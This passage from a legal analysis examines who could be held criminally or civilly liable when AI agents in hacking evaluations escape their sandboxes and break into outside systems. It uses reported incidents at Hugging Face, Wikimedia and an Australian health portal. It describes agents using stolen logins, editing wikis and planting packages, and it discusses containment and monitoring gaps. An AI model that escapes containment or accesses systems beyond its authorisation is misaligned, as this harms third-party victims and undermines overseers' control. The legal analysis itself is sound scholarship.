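President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409) on 2 June 2026, about five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases under the CFAA and the identity-fraud and wire-fraud statutes against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". One of its examples is "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data or information" that somebody then uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

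The law firm ArentFox Schiff's commentary *Trump's New AI EO* suggests that the mention of AI agents may signal that the Department will pursue "novel theories of liability involving autonomous AI systems". On the most aggressive theory, the wording on AI agents would cover the shop owner, who employed an agent that accessed data unlawfully.

That reading is strained, because the word "to" describes the agent's purpose. If you hire a builder to extend your kitchen and the builder knocks a hole in the neighbour's wall, you have not hired a builder to knock a hole in the wall. "Unlawfully" also refers to the existing statutes, under which the shop owner's access was no crime because it was not intentional. The example fits the extortionist exactly but fits a hacking test badly, even apart from intent, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face sought the data to pass the test, and passing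 a test is not a crime.

A wider reading would make no difference in court, because only Congress can create a federal crime. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands On AI Oversight* (2026) and the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) both conclude that section 4 adds no new offences. Charging wire fraud instead, which normally carries up to 20 years in prison, would not help either, because it requires an intent to defraud.

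The order can affect which cases prosecutors bring. Before charging anyone under the CFAA, they must consider whether a prosecution would serve a substantial federal interest, and a presidential instruction makes that easier to show. A developer whose agents escape might therefore face a more determined investigation than it would have in May. The developer could not get a charge dismissed by arguing that the order was aimed at other kinds of criminals, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

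### A developer, and the evaluator that left the network connected

If a developer was testing its own model when the agent logged in to the database, the developer probably accessed the database, for the same reasons that apply to OpenAI and Hugging Face. But if none of its staff meant the agent to enter an outsider's system, there is no intent to attribute to the company. According to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, law firms point out that no court has yet decided how to determine intent when a program causes an intrusion.

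The developer's legal position depends on what its staff do once they discover the intrusion. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, found signs that Claude had reached the internet, and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day. If a manager instead saw that the agent was inside the customer database and let it finish because the company needed the score, the manager would intend the access that followed. The company would probably be guilty as well, since the manager was doing their job and acting for the company's benefit.

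Developers often hire somebody else to build the test. Suppose an outside evaluator built this one and left its network connected to the internet. This is roughly what happened at Irregular, which ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* describes as a Tel Aviv security-testing company. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular and says neither knew about it until July. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also describes internet access as "unintentionally made available".

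Neither company has explained exactly what each had misunderstood. This could matter because Irregular also argues that realistic tests sometimes require controlled internet access, since real attackers use the internet. An engineer who didn't know that the network was connected was at most careless. One who connected it deliberately, assuming that Anthropic knew and had told the model, knew that the model could reach other people's computers, which is closer to recklessness. Neither engineer would be guilty of hacking under the CFAA, because neither wanted the model to enter a stranger's system.

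A prosecutor's best argument would be that the testers had in effect ordered the attack, because they told the model to break into a company whose name matched a real web address. Irregular's account weakens this argument. Its engineers normally check that an invented name is not already in use, but they missed this little-known domain. They also gave the model the simulated target's addresses, which were inside Irregular's own network. Anthropic concedes that the prompt set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. Failing to tell the model to stay within the addresses it was given was a serious omission in a hacking test, but it was not an order to attack the real company.

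Irregular attributes part of the delay in noticing the incidents to the scale of its work. It runs thousands of simulations for each model, usually within 48 to 72 hours, and the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps in. The scale explains why nobody spotted a particular intrusion, but not why nobody checked the connection. Irregular also traces the problem to a single test scenario, but the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July each involved a different scenario. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in a test by the same partner. If the network was open, on and off, for half a year, a jury in a negligence case would probably be unsympathetic, but repeated carelessness still doesn't amount to intent.

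Dividing the work between two companies makes a prosecution even harder. The rule from the Bank of New England case lets a court combine what different employees of one company know. Here, the developer knew what it had told the model in the prompt, and the evaluator had built the network. To combine their knowledge, a prosecutor would have to show that the evaluator was the developer's legal agent, and even that would prove only knowledge.

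Carelessness by evaluators will be harder to excuse in future. Since August, Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to keep the models off the internet by default, verify this before each evaluation, and have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins. It also wants boundaries phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment, which may be false. An evaluator that agreed to this and skipped the checks would almost certainly be negligent. The live-monitoring requirement is the most likely to create criminal liability, because an engineer who gets an alert and lets the agent continue can't claim that nobody knew about the intrusion.

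### Government testers and § 1030(f)

AISI connected its agents to the internet on purpose. If one of them had used the stolen password, AISI would have intended the connection but not the login, so a hacking charge against AISI would fail for the same reason as a charge against the evaluator. AISI also terminated all its runs within an hour of the first alert, so it would be hard to argue that its staff let anything continue. It admits that it had once judged the risk of open internet access acceptable and was too slow to revisit that judgment as models improved, but this is not an admission of intent.

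American agencies have an additional defence. Under section 1030(f), the CFAA does not prohibit "any lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a federal, state or local law enforcement agency, or of a US intelligence agency. The FBI therefore does not commit a crime when it searches a suspect's server under a warrant.

AISI falls outside the exception because it is British, but an American testing body could fall outside it too. Executive Order 14409 gives a role in designing tests of models' hacking ability to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department that is neither a police force nor an intelligence agency. The National Security Agency is an intelligence agency, and its director decides under the same order which models count as "covered frontier models". But § 1030(f) protects only lawfully authorised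 activity, and legal authority to measure a model's hacking ability does not include authority to read a private company's customer records. If a model escaped an NSA test, the agency's staff would do better to rely on their lack of intent.

It is less clear whether the exception protects private companies that work for the government. In August 2026 the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* set up a programme in which vetted companies carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups for the government and under its supervision. According to Lawfare, the memorandum appears to rely on an exemption in the CFAA. But The Next Web's *Private US companies can now run cyber operations abroad* quotes lawyers at Jenner & Block as saying that no court has addressed the point.

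The companies have a decent argument, since an agency can act only through people, and an operation that it approves and supervises is arguably its own activity. But the argument covers only what the agency approved. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* notes that nothing in the memorandum rules out AI agents. Suppose a contractor's agent has approval to enter a ransomware gang's server and logs in to our company's database instead. No agency approved that, so § 1030(f) would not cover it. The contractor's staff would still have a good defence of mistake, because they meant the agent to break into only a computer that they believed they were allowed to enter. An evaluator that only tests models for a government client has no such approval, so the exception does not cover it.

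### A foreign state's laboratory

If a laboratory run by a foreign ministry sends the agent into the database to steal the records, the officials who gave the order have committed the offence of obtaining information. They may have acted lawfully under their own country's law, but § 1030(f) excuses only American agencies. Governments and companies already suspect states of using AI in this way. Just Security mentions a 2025 report by Anthropic that a China-linked group had used Claude for espionage with little human input, and an AI-assisted attack on Taiwan in August 2026 that investigators suspect China-linked entities carried out. The group's use of Claude did not by itself make Anthropic an offender in the espionage case.

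Immunity complicates the prosecution. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act protects foreign states from most civil suits in American courts. In *Turkiye Halk Bankasi v. United States* (2023), a case about a Turkish state-owned bank, the Supreme Court held that the Act does not apply to criminal cases, but left open whether an older, judge-made immunity applies to them. In practice, prosecutors charge individuals. In 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, even though they had presumably acted on orders. Officials can claim immunity for official acts, but judges seldom have to rule on such claims because most of these defendants are never brought before an American court.

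If the agent had escaped from a test at the ministry's laboratory, nobody there would have intended the intrusion and there would be no crime. It would be hard to find out whether this had happened, because a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to let outside investigators read its AI agents' reasoning, as OpenAI did. A spy agency could claim that a deliberate operation was an escaped test, and investigators could mistake a real accident for espionage. American prosecutors would have to consult the Department of Justice's national security lawyers and consider international relations and whether another country was likely to prosecute the case effectively.

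The foreign state might have to pay even if no individual was guilty. The law of state responsibility, usually cited from articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, determines when one state must answer to another for breaking international law. Under these articles, a state is responsible for what its own organs do, even when officials exceed their instructions. It is responsible for what a private company does mainly when the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. An escape from a ministry's laboratory could therefore be attributed to the state, while an escape from a private laboratory in the same city usually would not be.

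The articles do not generally require intent, although a particular international obligation may. They do require a breach, and governments disagree about whether entering a computer in another country is one. Some regard it as a violation of sovereignty. Britain has maintained since 2018 that international law has no such rule specific to cyber activity, beyond the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. On that view, Britain would probably not be in breach if one of AISI's agents read a company's customer database. If there was a breach, the responsible state would have to stop and make reparation, which could include the $50,000. The claim would belong to the US government rather than the company, and it could not lead to a prison sentence for anyone.

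### A copy that nobody runs

In the last case, the agent is a copy of a model that has installed itself on hijacked computers, and no person is giving it instructions. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) take this possibility seriously, citing Anthropic's October 2026 research on whether models can replicate themselves without a data centre.

The *Perplexity* ruling doesn't help here because nobody is using this agent as a tool. No person accesses the database or intends the intrusion when it happens, so the prosecutor has to trace the copy back to whoever started it running. Someone who deliberately released a model to spread through other people's computers would be guilty, much as Morris was. A developer whose laboratory the copy escaped from would not be guilty, because the developer didn't intend the intrusion. If the developer later learned of the escape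 and did nothing, that would be disgraceful, but the CFAA does not punish a failure to act.

Blycha and colleagues use the term "legal attribution gap" for the problem that there is no one to hold responsible. They propose a public registry that would tie every AI agent to an identified person or company, and want organisations to admit only registered agents. A registry might work well for agents that announce themselves, such as shopping assistants. It would not have helped our company, because an agent that logs in with an employee's password looks like the employee. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits.

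The authorities would probably care more about shutting the copy down than about whom to charge. In 2021 the FBI obtained a warrant to remove malicious code from hundreds of privately owned servers without asking the owners, and § 1030(f) would cover a similar operation against a runaway agent. But a federal judge normally issues such a warrant to seize evidence of a crime or property used in one. Investigators could suspect a crime in good faith at first, because the intrusion would look like the work of a human hacker. Their legal position would become more awkward if they established that no person was behind it.

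The table gives the likely result under the CFAA for each actor, assuming the same stolen password, the same database and the same $50,000 bill.

| Who is behind the agent | Likely criminal result | What it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionist who orders the intrusion | Guilty of obtaining information, with the higher maximum, and of extortion | Proof of who gave the order |
| Customer on a lawful errand | Not guilty, unless the customer learns of the login and tells the agent to continue | Intent |
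| Developer testing its own model | Not guilty, unless an employee knowingly lets the intrusion continue, in which case probably the company too | Intent, then attribution |
| Outside evaluator that left the network connected | Not guilty, even if very careless | Intent |
| Government testing body | Not guilty if the intrusion was an accident; US police and intelligence agencies are also exempt for lawfully authorised operations | Intent; § 1030(f) |
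| Foreign state's laboratory | Officials who ordered it are guilty but hard to bring to trial; an escape from a test is no crime | Intent; immunity |
| Copy with no operator | Nobody is guilty, unless somebody released it meaning it to break into computers | Access by a person; intent at the time of release |

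## How British, European and US state law treat the same intrusion

The results in that table all come from one statute, and other legislatures define hacking offences differently. In Britain, a prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone got into the victim's computer. In California, someone who knowingly causes access can be guilty even if they did not want it to happen. These differences could decide the case of a tester who knew what the agents were doing, but they matter much less for one who was only careless, because nearly all hacking offences require intent or knowledge.

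### Intent under the Computer Misuse Act

Britain's main hacking statute is the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. Under section 1, a person commits the basic offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

The conduct element of the section 1 offence is easy to satisfy. *Computer Misuse Act*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, points out that the computer that performs the function can be the defendant's own. The break-in need not succeed. Greig (2026) reports in *Wikimedia Foundation* that OpenAI agents tried and failed to compromise a note-taking tool hosted by the foundation, which runs Wikipedia. A human who did that to a British website would have committed the full offence, not just an attempt.

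A British prosecutor could avoid the argument about whether OpenAI or its agents accessed Hugging Face, because an OpenAI engineer who started a run on ExploitGym caused a computer to perform a function. But section 1 covers only access that the defendant intended, and the engineer did not intend the access to Hugging Face. The engineer did intend the agents to secure access to the flag, but that was data on OpenAI's own test machine, where the access was authorised.

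The intent need not be directed at any particular computer. An engineer who told the agents to find the answers in other people's systems would be guilty even if they had never heard of Hugging Face. The testers at Irregular, who thought the target was theirs, would have a defence, because the prosecutor must prove that the defendant knew the access was unauthorised. Under the guidance, recklessness about authorisation is not enough.

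English law may be harsher than the CFAA on a tester who sees what is happening. A jury may find that a defendant intended a result if the defendant knew it was virtually certain, so it could find that a tester who starts a 51st run after 50 intrusions intended the next one. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld his conviction for arson because someone who accidentally creates a danger and then notices it must take reasonable steps to deal with it. Whether a court would extend that rule to section 1 is uncertain, but an employee who watched agents enter another company's servers and left them running would be in much the same position as Miller.

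### Where recklessness is enough

Under section 3, a person is guilty if they do an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, know that it is unauthorised, and either intend or are reckless about certain kinds of harm, including impairing the computer, hindering access to data and making data less reliable. Causing an act counts as doing it. The law firm HSF Kramer thinks this wording may cover the use of an AI agent, but notes that the recklessness concerns the harm a deliberate act may cause. The offence does not seem to cover someone who did not know there would be any act against a third party's computer. The CFAA's offence of reckless damage has the same limit.

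Harm is easier to prove under English law than damage is under the CFAA. In *Zezev* (2002), an English court held that data becomes less reliable if a computer records that information came from one person when it came from another. When agents used other people's logins at Hugging Face, the company's records presumably attributed the agents' actions to the account holders. Logging in with a stolen password probably does not count as damage under the CFAA.

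Section 3 also covers temporary interference. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the Wikimedia Foundation believes that traffic from OpenAI's agents "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. A human who knowingly sent unauthorised traffic to a British site, aware that the site might crash, could be guilty under section 3.

Section 3ZA covers serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. Nothing that happened at Hugging Face was nearly that serious. Even if escaped agents shut down a hospital, the testers would not be guilty under this section unless they knew about the unauthorised act.

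Section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018 comes closest to covering a reckless tester. It criminalises knowingly or recklessly obtaining personal data without the consent of the organisation that controls it. If a tester realises that agents may escape and collect strangers' personal details, unreasonably takes that risk, and the agents do collect them, a prosecutor could argue that the tester recklessly obtained the data through the agents. The penalty is only a fine, and the offence would not cover source code or test answers, which were most of what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face.

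| Offence | What the defendant must intend or know | What recklessness can cover | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1, access | Intends the access and knows it is unauthorised | Nothing | 2 years |
| Section 3, impairment | Knows the act is unauthorised | The impairment | 10 years |
| Section 3ZA, serious damage | Knows the act is unauthorised | The serious damage | 14 years, or life in the worst cases |
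| Data Protection Act, section 170 | Nothing beyond recklessness | Obtaining personal data without consent | Fine |

Section 3A makes it an offence to supply a program believing it is likely to be used to commit one of the Act's hacking offences. This could apply to a developer that sells a hacking model to people it believes are criminals. It doesn't cover an escape, because an agent's break-in is not an offence if no human is guilty of it.

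### Whether reckless release should be a crime

*OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a commentary by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, concludes that section 1 does not appear to cover the incident. It identifies "a potential legislative gap" over whether, and when, it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real-world cyber harm.

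The firm did not draft the offence, but a narrow version might apply to anyone who runs an AI system knowing that it can break into computers by itself, if the system then enters somebody else's computer and the person was reckless about that happening. Since *R v G* (2003), recklessness in English criminal law has generally meant being aware of a risk that it is unreasonable to take. OpenAI's staff could therefore argue that they thought they had repaired the package service, or that the test was important enough to justify the remaining risk.

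Parliament could instead punish negligence, as it does with careless driving. It could also follow the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, under which the owner of a dog that is dangerously out of control can be guilty without proof of carelessness. Either offence should avoid the word "release", because OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage in the case that prompted the idea.

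Britain also has "failure to prevent" offences, which make companies liable when people associated with them pay bribes, help others evade tax or commit fraud. Adding hacking to the list would not close the gap, because an associated person must still have committed the underlying crime.

The main objection to a new offence is that it would deter testing. In written evidence to the UK Parliament, critics of the present Act cite a 2023 survey in which 71% of threat intelligence researchers worried about breaching it by accident. According to The Record, industry bodies say some British firms already route sensitive research through countries with clearer laws. But these researchers may need to enter systems, such as a criminal's server, without the owner's permission, whereas an AI developer can test its model on its own machines.

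An offence of recklessness seems defensible, since it would deter only people who know they are taking a risk, and a jury would have to find that risk unreasonable. An offence of negligence is harder to justify, because even a cautious tester couldn't be sure what a jury would later consider careful enough. Some tests might move abroad, and the AISI staff who connected agents to the open internet would have had reason to worry.

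British reform is heading towards more protection for security researchers. In May 2026 the government promised to update the Computer Misuse Act through a National Security Bill, and the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* calls for a statutory defence for good-faith work. Such a defence would do little to help OpenAI, which was not researching Hugging Face's security.

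### British companies and their senior managers

To convict a company of most crimes, British prosecutors used to have to show that the offender was its "directing mind and will", which was almost impossible in a large organisation. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* replaced that requirement on 29 June 2026, ten days before the attack on Hugging Face began. A company is now guilty of any crime that one of its senior managers commits while using actual or apparent authority. A summary by the law firm CMS, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, lists computer misuse among the offences this covers, for example where a senior manager orders hacking for corporate espionage.

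A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities, or in deciding how they should be run. The head of OpenAI's hacking tests might qualify if those tests are a substantial part of the company's work. An engineer who only starts the runs would not qualify. US federal law is broader because any employee's crime can be attributed to the company.

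In another respect the British rule is stricter on companies. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) notes that the senior manager need not have meant to benefit the company and that a good compliance programme is no defence. A manager who let an intrusion continue out of curiosity could therefore make the company guilty.

Section 250 would still not make OpenAI guilty of an accidental intrusion. The senior manager must personally commit the whole offence, including its mental element, and the AI agent cannot be a senior manager because the definition covers only an "individual". How courts will interpret the rest is uncertain. A 2023 statute used the same test for economic crimes, but prosecutors had brought no cases under it by July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke.

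### Lack of supervision in European law

The Budapest Convention is a 2001 treaty on cybercrime that Britain, the United States and most EU countries have joined. Article 2 requires members to criminalise access to a computer system "without right" when it is committed intentionally. EU Directive 2013/40, which sets minimum rules for hacking offences in the member states it binds, likewise covers only intentional acts. Its preamble adds that it does not impose criminal liability on a person who did not know the access was unauthorised. Countries may go further than either requires, so a British offence of reckless release would not conflict with the convention.

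The directive requires countries to criminalise access only where the intruder gets past a security measure and the case is not minor. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents made to a programming wiki between May and June. If the wiki let anyone edit it, the agents did not get past a security measure, and even a human who made the same edits would probably not have committed illegal access. A prosecutor would have to argue that the edits unlawfully altered data.

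Article 12 of the convention and article 10 of the directive also require countries to make a company liable when someone in a leading position commits an offence for its benefit. The company must also be liable when poor supervision by someone in such a position allows a person under the company's authority to do so.

The rule on supervision applies only if a person under the company's authority has committed an offence, so it does not cover an AI agent acting alone. OpenAI's agents were under its authority in the ordinary sense, and better supervision might well have stopped them, but the convention refers expressly to a "natural person", meaning a human being. The directive refers only to a "person", which might include a contractor such as Irregular, but an AI agent has no legal personality. Carelessness by the managers is enough, but the subordinate must have acted with intent if the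 offence is illegal access.

The rule would matter if a poorly supervised junior engineer deliberately let the agents continue because the company wanted the results. Under section 250, the engineer's crime would not make a British company guilty, because the engineer is not a senior manager. In an EU country, the company could face a penalty, though not necessarily a criminal conviction. Germany, for example, fines companies through its law on regulatory offences. Managers can be liable under that law for negligent supervision, but only if proper supervision would have prevented the underlying violation or made it much harder.

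### California and other states

California's hacking statute, Penal Code § 502, punishes someone who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" any computer. "Knowingly" is easier to prove than the CFAA's mental element, "intentionally", so the tester who starts run 51 would have a weak defence in California. But awareness of a risk is not knowledge, so OpenAI's staff would not be guilty just because they realised that agents might get out.

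Testers who mistake a real company for part of the exercise may fare worse under this wording. They know they are causing a computer to be accessed, and it is debatable whether the offence also requires them to know they lack permission. If it doesn't, they would probably have to show that their mistake was reasonable. Irregular could say that it normally checks whether invented names are in use, but a prosecutor could reply that it had left the network connected to the internet.

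The statute also covers more conduct than the CFAA. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that some of its offences require only knowing access followed by taking or using data without permission. An insider who misuses a valid login can therefore be guilty, even though the CFAA would not apply after *Van Buren*. A first offence of mere access that causes no injury carries only a fine of up to $1,000, but the maximum rises to three years' imprisonment if the victim has to spend more than $5,000.

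In the *Perplexity* case, the state claim failed because the judges thought the user caused the access. OpenAI was its own user, so this reasoning would not protect it. Bot Mutiny reports that a nonprofit has already filed a civil suit alleging that the Hugging Face intrusion violated California's hacking law. The nonprofit, like a prosecutor, would still have to show that OpenAI acted knowingly.

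Connecticut and Delaware make it an offence to "intentionally or recklessly" disrupt computer services, or cause their disruption, without authorisation. Neither state's offence separately requires intentional access, so in theory both could cover a tester who knew that escaped agents might take down somebody's service. The offences fit an outage like Wikimedia's better than the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents mainly took data and control. Delaware has opened an investigation into OpenAI, which is incorporated there, but it could ordinarily prosecute only if some of the conduct or its results occurred in the state.

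### When the developer and the victim are in different countries

OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, so a British prosecution over the July attack is unlikely. The Computer Misuse Act requires a significant link with the United Kingdom, usually that the accused or the target computer was there at the time. The Act could also cover a British citizen working at OpenAI in California, if the conduct was a crime under local law too.

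The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance suggests that activity passing through a server in England or Wales may be enough to establish jurisdiction. That could matter for agents that work through hijacked machines, but the Act does not list it as a jurisdictional link. Jurisdiction is easier to establish for AISI's exercise, because the Act applies to testers in Britain wherever the victim's computers are.

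The rules on companies also extend abroad. Section 250 exempts a company if all the conduct occurred outside the United Kingdom and the company would not have committed the offence by doing the same thing itself. If a senior manager in San Francisco deliberately sent agents into a server in London, the exemption would not apply, because the target was in London and the company would therefore have committed the offence by doing the same thing itself. O'Melveny's *Section 250 Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that the section applies to companies incorporated elsewhere.

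The EU directive similarly requires a member state to claim jurisdiction when either the offender or the target system is on its territory. California law treats someone who causes access from one jurisdiction to a computer in another as having personally accessed it in both. Several countries can therefore claim the same case. Under the Budapest Convention, they should consult each other, where appropriate, about which of them should prosecute.

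*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports a cross-border case in which an OpenAI agent obtained public and non-public files from an Australian government health statistics site in June. Australian federal law allows prosecutors to prove a company's intention by showing that its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, so they have less need to find a guilty manager. But an employee, agent or officer must still have carried out the conduct, and it is doubtful that software counts as any of these.

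Even a country with jurisdiction may be unable to gain custody of the accused. The extradition treaty between Britain and the United States generally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. If Parliament created an offence of reckless release and Congress did not, Britain might be unable to have an American engineer extradited for it.

### Reporting a breach that no human committed

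A victim's duty to report a data breach does not depend on anyone's guilt. The British and EU versions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) define a personal data breach as a security failure that leads to outcomes such as "accidental or unlawful" loss, disclosure or access. HSF Kramer therefore concludes that an attack by an AI agent triggers the same duties as one by a human. The organisation responsible for the data must tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It can send further details later.

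These rules can apply to an American company that offers services to people in Britain or the EU. If the agents used the logins of any Hugging Face users there, the company may have had to report. The NIS2 directive sets separate deadlines for organisations that provide essential services in the EU. After a significant incident, they must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

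Victims of AI agents may not know they have anything to report until the developer tells them. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the Australian intrusion happened on 18 June, and OpenAI found it in mid-August and emailed a public government inbox on 10 September. OpenAI has since accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

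The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. HSF Kramer cautions that whether an incident is "serious" depends on its consequences, so a break-in that does little harm may not qualify.

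Britain is considering something similar. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. A week later the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on learning from such incidents, leaving the details to later regulations, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks, quoted in Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026), argues that mandatory reporting will have little effect unless developers also monitor their agents as they run. Reports also may not reach the victim, since a developer can satisfy the EU's rule by telling the authorities without telling the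 company its agents broke into.

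## Civil claims that need no proof of a crime

A victim that learns whose agents broke into its servers can sue them without waiting for a prosecutor. In most kinds of civil case, it doesn't have to show that anyone meant to break in, and carelessness is often enough. The evidence that OpenAI was careless is much stronger than the evidence that anyone there wanted an intrusion. This is the main reason many lawyers expect these cases to end up in civil court.

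State authorities have mostly taken the same approach. In August, 15 attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter that told it to keep its records and mentioned possible breaches of consumer-protection law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama is separately investigating whether OpenAI broke that state's consumer-protection laws, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

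### The CFAA's own civil claim

One civil claim does depend on proving the offence. Section 1030(g) of the CFAA lets anyone who suffers damage or loss "by reason of a violation of this section" sue the violator. The plaintiff doesn't need a conviction but must prove every element of one of the hacking offences, to the lower civil standard. Amazon brought this kind of claim against Perplexity and had difficulty with the access element. Hugging Face could probably prove access but would fail to prove intent, for the same reason a prosecutor would. The lower standard helps when the evidence is finely balanced, but there is hardly any evidence that someone at OpenAI wanted the break-in.

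The plaintiff must also show one of the listed harms that raise the sentence for the damage offences, usually the $5,000 of loss. Damage to ten or more computers is on that list but doesn't entitle anyone to sue. The owners of the 15 systems that ran Claude Mythos 5's malicious package would therefore have to show that their costs add up to $5,000. If that loss is the only listed harm, the court can award only economic damages, so a user whose private files an agent had read would get nothing for the distress.

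Since 2001 the subsection has also barred claims for "the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". OpenAI could use this against a plaintiff who argued under the CFAA that the sandbox was badly built. The bar also protects JFrog, whose package service contained the flaws that the agents exploited. But it applies only to suits under § 1030(g), so a plaintiff can still sue for negligence under state law.

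### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused damage that the law compensates. Foreseeability matters to duty, breach and causation, and means something slightly different for each.

California law presumes that people owe others ordinary care, and its courts make exceptions only for broad categories of cases. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a lorry driver had stopped beside a freeway for a snack, and a motorist died after running into the trailer. To decide duty, the state's Supreme Court asked whether drivers who stop beside freeways can generally expect collisions, not whether this driver could have expected this one. Here the question is whether companies that test hacking models with the safeguards off can generally expect break-ins at other companies. They almost certainly can, since sandboxes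 are partly meant to prevent such break-ins.

Whether there was a breach depends on the particular test. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Suppose it costs $3,000 to check that a test network has no internet connection, and an intrusion would cost the victim $500,000. Under Hand's formula, skipping the check is careless if the chance of an intrusion is above 0.6%. Juries don't normally do this calculation, but they weigh much the same factors.

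The formula weighs against Irregular, because checking a connection takes little effort. OpenAI had at least repaired the package service before it restarted its tests, so a plaintiff would have to argue that it should have taken a more burdensome precaution, such as keeping the service offline until staff understood everything the agents had done with it, or having someone watch the outgoing traffic. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, so even a tiny chance of escape per agent could add up to a large overall chance. A jury in a negligence case should consider that overall chance.

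If a reasonable developer would have seen the signs of an escape, OpenAI also couldn't defend itself by saying that its staff missed them.

Damage may be harder to prove than it looks, because negligence law usually doesn't compensate purely financial loss. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near a leaking gas storage facility lost customers when thousands of residents moved out. The California Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover the lost income, because the leak had not injured anyone there or damaged their property. According to a ChatGPT-written analysis of the state's complaint, published in *California sued OpenAI* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), Hugging Face's entire security team spent two weeks on the clean-up. OpenAI could argue that this loss was purely financial. Hugging Face could reply that the agents had damaged its servers and the team was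 repairing them, which seems right for the machines it rebuilt. A customer who only had to change some passwords would have a much weaker claim.

### Blaming the AI

A careless defendant can sometimes escape liability if someone else's independent and unforeseeable decision led to the harm. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI from defending itself by saying that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports. OpenAI therefore can't argue in California that it escapes liability because the agents themselves decided to breach Hugging Face.

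AB 316 doesn't make developers automatically liable. A defendant can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. OpenAI can't argue that the agents did it and not the company, but it can argue that no reasonable developer would have expected agents to do such a thing. The two arguments are similar, and defence lawyers will probably rely heavily on the second. How much AB 316 changes will depend on how strictly judges distinguish between them.

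Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), the nonprofit suing OpenAI under California's hacking statute, Penal Code § 502, cites AB 316 in its complaint of 29 September to head off the argument that the agents were the hackers. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of putting a "computer contaminant" into Hugging Face's systems. AB 316 may help LASST prove access, but it does not address state of mind, so LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly.

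LASST also faces the difficulty that nobody hacked it. AB 316 refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and § 502 lets only the owner or lessee of the computer or data sue. A nonprofit would more naturally sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. LASST might be able to meet this requirement, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted that an association can do so by diverting staff time to counter the defendant's conduct. The state doesn't have to show any loss of its own.

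### People v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants in *People v. OpenAI* are OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. The state brings two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance.

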